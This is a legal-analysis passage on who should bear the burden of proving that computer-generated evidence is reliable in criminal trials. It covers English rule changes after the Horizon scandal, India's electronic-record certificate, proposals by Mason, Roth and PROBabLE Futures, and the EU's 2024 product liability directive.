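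The new amendment had cross-party support. The Conservative spokesman, Richard Keen, called the need to remove the presumption "now clear" and asked what had happened to the call for evidence, according to Parallel Parliament. But after meeting Levitt, Arbuthnot had the impression that she intended to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too, and the Bill became law. Arbuthnot accepted the plan for the time being but noted that it left the presumption in place.

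The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes these rules, considered a draft on 1 May 2026. Members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly, according to the minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). They approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate.

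The draft was meant to promote compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of them, section 129, applies when a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied. The party using the output must then prove that the information was accurate. The section expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated. Better compliance would help defendants when somebody has typed in a wrong figure, but it would not have helped the subpostmaster in Dalmellington, because the total was wrong even though she had entered the correct amount.

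On 29 June, the committee made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*. These amend Parts 18 and 24 of the Criminal Procedure Rules but nothing in between, so the parts on expert evidence and hearsay are unchanged.

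## Who should carry the burden of proof

The amended Criminal Procedure Rules of June 2026 left the English presumption in place, and people still disagree about whether and how to replace it. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the barrister Mason (2025) told the Ministry of Justice that whoever offers a computer's result should have to prove that it is reliable, and PROBabLE Futures told it the same. Mason adds that some doubt about the computer should be enough to rebut the existing presumption.

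### The case for the party that offers the result

The party that offers a result usually controls the system that produced it, or has a contract with the company that does. A prosecutor can ask the laboratory for logs that a defendant may not know exist. Mason lists "knowing what questions to ask" among the barriers defendants face, along with funding and finding a suitable expert. But sometimes neither side controls the system, as when a prosecutor relies on a foreign phone company's records or a defendant relies on her phone's location for an alibi. A strict rule could exclude her alibi evidence, as the Law Commission warned about section 69. Courts could avoid this by requiring less proof for a defendant's evidence than for the prosecution's, since she only has to raise a reasonable doubt.

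Proof is also cheaper per use for an institution that uses the same machine many times. Suppose independent testing of a breath-testing machine costs £500,000, and the police use that model for 250,000 breath tests. That is £2 per breath test, but a single defendant who commissioned the testing would have to pay the whole £500,000. Sometimes, though, the accused can provide evidence more cheaply. PROBabLE Futures gives the example of Peter Marrable, whom the authorities summoned in 2020 for driving at 72 mph in a temporary 50 mph zone. He used his own GPS data to show that the speed camera was wrong. A driver who blows into a police machine usually has no comparable record. The cost argument therefore supports requiring the police to produce what only they could have recorded, but not everything.

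Wrongful conviction is generally considered a worse error than wrongful acquittal. If it is ten times as bad, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt, p, satisfies:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10

So p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. The objection is that the criminal standard of proof already takes this into account, and that applying it again to each piece of evidence would exclude too much. Suppose three independent tests all point to the accused, and each would incriminate an innocent person one time in five. None is convincing alone, but all three together would incriminate an innocent person less than 1% of the time.

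This is a good objection to PROBabLE Futures' proposal that the prosecution should prove beyond reasonable doubt that each such result is reliable. The objection is much weaker when a single result is the whole case, as in most Horizon prosecutions and many breath-test cases, because a court that doubts the result must also doubt the defendant's guilt.

PROBabLE Futures expects institutions to check and maintain their software more carefully if they can't otherwise use its output in court. In Massachusetts, the breath-testing office had to seek accreditation before its results could be used in court. But a burden of proof may also lead engineers to record fewer errors, if a long error log would hurt their company in court. The two-stage disclosure proposal partly deals with this by treating a missing log as a reason to demand more proof. An incomplete log is harder to deal with, and courts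 would probably need outside auditors to notice the omissions.

### The case for presuming that computers work

Most devices work most of the time, and calling an engineer whenever somebody offers a text message in evidence would be unreasonable. But a low average error rate is weak evidence that a result is correct when the prosecution selected that result because it looked wrong, as with Horizon's shortfalls. Mason would limit the presumption that a device was working properly to kinds of instrument that courts already accept as generally trustworthy, and he doubts whether even those deserve it now that software controls most of them.

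The condition of the device may not be the main problem. Presuming that the breath-testing machines in New Jersey and Massachusetts were working would have been mostly correct, but it would not have protected drivers from bad calibration.

The government mainly worries that requiring proof in every case would bring the courts to a standstill. Mason proposes that the parties first agree on the evidence neither disputes, such as an ordinary exchange of emails. The court would then order technical disclosure and expert evaluation only for the rest. PROBabLE Futures would also exempt emails, photographs and other material that a device merely stores from the requirement. These limits should remove most of the extra work, provided defendants don't dispute everything.

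Mason also cites the lawyer Graham Smith's observation that, apart from road traffic cases, hardly any reported cases show a party explicitly relying on the presumption. Mason adds that parties may have relied on it without the law reports recording this, and argues that the prosecution did so against Seema Misra. If lawyers do rarely need the presumption, abolishing it would burden the courts less than ministers fear, though fewer defendants might benefit than reformers hope.

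Some defendants would raise empty challenges. PROBabLE Futures cites a complaint that lawyers in drink-driving cases ask for "copious" documents about calibration "in the underlying hope that these are not produced". If the police fail to find the papers one time in 20, and the case then collapses, a guilty driver loses nothing by asking and gains a 5% chance of acquittal. The police could remove this incentive by publishing every machine's calibration records as they make them. A request would then achieve nothing if the records were complete, and if some were missing, innocent drivers could see that too.

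Roth (2024) argues in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that cross-examination is much less useful against a machine than against a person. A programmer can explain broadly how a program works, but the result in a particular case came from the program's calculations, not from anything in the programmer's mind. This weakens another possible argument for the presumption, that the defence is free to cross-examine the prosecution's expert. In *Caneiro*, for example, Christopher Godin could unsettle the analyst Danielle Reed only because he knew how to use STRmix and had it on a laptop.

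### Nobody can prove that manipulation was impossible

The hardest objection to putting the burden of proof on a laboratory is that the laboratory can't prove a universal negative. The claim that nobody could have manipulated a result covers every method of manipulation, including ones nobody has thought of, so no amount of testing could establish it. A defendant needs only one good example to prove that somebody did manipulate the result, so it may seem fairer to make her find one.

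The logic is correct, but a court doesn't need the universal claim. It needs to know whether an alteration of a plausible kind would probably have left a trace that somebody would have found. A laboratory can support a claim of that kind with attack tests, as long as the claim is specific:

"If one analyst or administrator had altered the instrument's recorded DNA data enough to change the likelihood ratio tenfold, our checks would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it within 30 days."

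Catching all of sixty secret test alterations would provide roughly enough evidence. This would take a lot of work, but the same tests are relevant to every case the laboratory handles until its procedures change.

Nobody knows f, the probability that somebody altered a given result, but a laboratory can use attack tests to measure d, the probability that its checks detect an alteration. The higher d is, the less f matters. With d = 0.95 and f = 1 in 200, the chance that somebody altered a result that passed the checks is about 1 in 4,000. Even with a pessimistic f of 1 in 20, it is about 1 in 380.

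A laboratory that chose which alterations its checks must catch would naturally choose the ones they already catch. Courts or a regulator should therefore set a minimum list based on known cases: swapped samples, edited measurements, unreported runs and changed reports. A defendant could add to the list by describing another alteration and saying who had the access to make it. She wouldn't need evidence that it had happened, which American courts usually want. The laboratory would have to show that its checks would have caught the alteration or admit that they might not have.

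Some possibilities will always remain, such as a conspiracy among everyone who handled the sample. The prosecution has never had to prove that such things are impossible. A jury can consider them just as it considers whether three apparently unconnected eyewitnesses have agreed to lie.

### Four intermediate designs

| Design | Who pays | What the other side gets | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
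| Certificate with a hash (India) | The party offering the record, who has to find an expert | The hash, the source device and a signed declaration | Software faults, and changes made before the hash |
| Duties that rise with complexity | Mostly the prosecution | A calibration certificate for simple devices, full validation data for complex ones | Faults in a system that somebody put in too low a tier |
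| A presumption earned by independent validation | The developer, who passes the cost on to laboratories | The validators' report, with its limits | Faults that the validators missed |
| Safeguards before use, with rights of access | The developer and the state | The program itself, its earlier outputs and help from experts | Faults that both the testers and the defence missed |

India's evidence statute, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam of 2023, comes closest to requiring proof every time. According to the text on India Code, the government's collection of laws, a party must submit a two-part certificate whenever it offers an electronic record under the Act's special provision for computer output. In the first part, the party identifies the device, declares that it was working properly or that any malfunction did not affect the record, and gives the record's hash. In the second part, an expert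 confirms the source device and the hash.

The declaration closely resembles section 69 and has the same weakness. The signers only have to make their statements to the best of their knowledge and belief, and the expert doesn't have to say that the software gives correct answers. A Fujitsu employee could in good faith have signed such a certificate for a Horizon shortfall. The form also accepts the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a dishonest party could prepare two different files with the same hash and certify one of them.

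Lawyers in Pune argued that the certificate was too hard for ordinary people to obtain, and that only a handful of government-approved bodies could sign it as experts. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of India rejected their challenge in *Pune Bar Association v Union of India* (2026), calling a hash "a sure way of identifying and verifying digital data". A hash can do this only once someone has calculated it. The judges thought that other people with proven skill might also qualify as experts but left the question open, so a litigant with a genuine recording may still not know whose signature she needs. Khichar's *The Evolving Enigma* criticises the Act for assuming that certification makes evidence reliable and that people have access to institutions that can certify it.

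PROBabLE Futures' three tiers would require the most evidence for the technology that is hardest to understand. For the top tier, which includes facial recognition, prosecutors would have to provide the sources of the training data, error rates for different demographic groups, and peer-reviewed validation studies. A breath-testing machine, in the bottom tier, would need only proof that it had been operated according to the manufacturer's guidelines, such as a calibration certificate. The defence could still ask for maintenance records.

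It is hard to decide what belongs in which tier. The project puts DNA mixture analysis in the middle tier, where courts would presume that a result is reliable once the prosecution had shown that the laboratory followed the manufacturer's protocols. Yet DNA mixture programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix fit the project's own description of the top tier well, because they take multiple inputs, process them probabilistically and produce results that need interpretation. A laboratory can also follow the manufacturer's protocol perfectly on a type of mixture for which nobody has validated the software, as the Minnesota laboratory may have done in *Porter*. The middle tier would be much safer if the prosecution also had to show that the software had been tested on samples like the one in the case.

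Under the third design, a developer earns the presumption by having independent people validate the program, and the presumption would apply only to the version and conditions they tested. This resembles the official type approval that British speed cameras need. It also rewards developers for doing what Jeanna Matthews wants vendors to do before any trial. But even good validation leaves some errors. A machine that passes 30,000 test runs may still be wrong once in 10,000 uses. A police force that used it 50,000 times a year could then get five wrong results annually, and the presumption would apply to all of them. A defendant would therefore still need a realistic way to rebut it.

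Indian law has a limited rule of this kind for alterations. If a record has "secure" status, the court must presume that nobody has altered it since it acquired that status, unless somebody proves otherwise. This presumption is reasonable because it covers only the period after a definite time.

Roth would add safeguards before trial and rely less on the judge to exclude evidence. American courts already take special precautions with eyewitness identifications and confessions, because cross-examination alone often can't reveal what went wrong earlier. Some places require police to videotape confessions. Roth thinks software needs such precautions even more, and that they would work well because the same program runs in many cases. She would require independent stress tests and studies under conditions relevant to the case. Sallavaci's *Algorithms on Trial* similarly argues that litigation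 alone shouldn't regulate forensic software, since a criminal trial is ultimately about whether the accused is guilty.

Roth would also give the defence a licence for the program, training, and a chance to test it with different inputs. Some companies now offer training only to law enforcement, and some researchers have been unable to get licences to study forensic software. The prosecution would have to disclose every earlier run of a DNA program on the sample, which could expose an analyst who ran it repeatedly and reported the most incriminating result. Roth's design is the only one of the four that directly addresses that kind of selection. It is also probably the most expensive, and it does little for a defendant whose lawyer lacks the time or money to use the access.

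### A breath test under three of the designs

Suppose a driver's true blood alcohol level is 0.077%, just under a legal limit of 0.08%. The technician who calibrated the machine skipped the independent thermometer check, as Marc Dennis did in New Jersey, and the test solution was too cold. The solution gave off less alcohol than the technician assumed, so his calibration made the machine read 7% too high. It shows 0.082%, and the police charge her.

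In an Indian certificate, an officer declares that the machine was working properly, and an expert confirms that the file came from this machine and that the hash matches. Both believe what they say. The court admits the result, and the driver is likely to be convicted unless she finds out about the thermometer herself.

In PROBabLE Futures' bottom tier, the prosecutor also has to produce the calibration certificate, and the driver can ask for the maintenance records. Her expert may notice if the technician left the temperature blank, but the records will look normal if he entered the expected temperature without measuring it.

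Now suppose the machine qualifies for a presumption, but only on the independent validators' condition that the thermometer automatically sends its reading to an outside log. The log has no reading for this calibration, so the presumption doesn't apply. The prosecution has to prove the driver's alcohol level in some other way, perhaps with a blood sample from the same night, or she goes free.

But so might a driver whose result was 0.15%, although the missing check could hardly explain a reading that high. The court can avoid this by asking how large an error could have gone undetected without the check. If the prosecution proves that the machine could have read at most 10% too high, a result of 0.15% means a true level of at least 0.136%, well over the limit. A result of 0.082% could mean a true level of only 0.075%, which is under the limit, so the missing check should help only the driver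 with the lower result.

### Trade secrets

Every design that gives the defence access to a program conflicts with developers' wish to keep their code secret. Developers have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a competitor who obtained the code could copy years of work. A company might also stop selling to laboratories if it thought each sale put its product at risk, and courts could then lose a good tool.

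Roth nevertheless opposes any trade-secret privilege when the code matters to a criminal case. She points out that developers could still charge licence fees and sue anyone who infringed their rights. She suggests that outsiders could carry out routine testing in private before trial, much as American regulators test medicines. PROBabLE Futures also accepts confidentiality orders and review by a trusted expert, but questions whether a criminal court should use a program too secret for even a controlled examination.

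This seems right, partly because courts have already managed it. The judges in *Pickett* and *Caneiro* ordered access to DNA programs under conditions that protected the companies. A leak could still cost the developer money, but that is a smaller harm than the years in prison a defendant may face because of secrecy. Governments can also act before the problem reaches a judge. A state laboratory can refuse to buy a program unless the contract allows defence experts and independent researchers to test it. Roth would go further and adopt a presumption in favour of open-source software, with prizes for people who develop it.

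### The European rule for defective products

EU countries are about to ease the burden of proof for people injured by defective software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new law in Germany also applies to apps and AI systems. The directive's stated reason for easing the burden of proof is that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person", as quoted in the National Law Review.

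The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But the court can help her in several ways. Suppose a radiotherapy machine burns a patient as the Therac-25 did, and the manufacturer denies that this is possible:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as medical records of burns that match an overdose.
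2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as error logs and reports of other accidents. Disclosure has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the machine was defective.
4. If it complies, but proof is still excessively difficult because of the technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The court then presumes it. It can presume the causal link in the same way.
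5. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption with evidence of its own.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. According to DataGuidance, claimants don't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are still divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

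A manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is close to proving a universal negative, but European lawmakers evidently considered it a reasonable requirement, at least when only money is at stake.

That last condition is one reason the directive's rules need not carry over to criminal trials. If a court wrongly finds a machine defective, the manufacturer loses money, which it can insure against and recover through its prices. A wrongly convicted person cannot pass a prison sentence on to others. Civil courts can therefore share the risk of error more evenly between the parties, while the European Convention on Human Rights requires criminal courts to presume that the accused is innocent.

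Copying the rule word for word could help the prosecution rather than the defendant, because the directive eases the burden on the party making the accusation. A prosecutor who found it excessively difficult to prove that a DNA program was sound could then ask the court to presume that it was. The directive also lets a manufacturer ask the claimant for evidence, but a criminal defendant generally has a right to stay silent.

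The reasoning about information still applies. The side that holds the records should have to produce them, and doubts should count against it if it doesn't. In a criminal case, this would normally mean excluding the result if the laboratory or its supplier withheld evidence the defence needed to test that result. A guilty person might then go free because a software company refused to cooperate, which is another reason for the state to secure access to such evidence when it buys the program.

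The directive would give limited help to someone imprisoned because of a faulty program. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or data, and the losses that result from these. It does not list imprisonment or purely financial loss. Someone in the European equivalent of a Horizon subpostmaster's position could claim for a depressive illness caused by the software, but would have to rely on other laws if she had lost only her savings and her liberty.
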